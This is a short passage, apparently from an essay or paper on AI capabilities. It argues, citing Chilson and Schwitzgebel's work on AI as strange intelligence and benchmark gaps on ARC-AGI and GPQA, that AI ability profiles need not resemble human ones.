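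Human profiles of ability may be an especially poor guide to those of AI systems. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that AI is likely to combine superhuman performance in some areas with surprising failures in others, including errors that few people would make. They also argue that a machine's high score on an intelligence test doesn't justify concluding that it has other useful abilities, even though the two may go together in humans. The difference between people's and models' results on ARC-AGI and GPQA supports their argument. So even if models with a shared architecture have similar profiles of ability, those profiles needn't resemble a human one.
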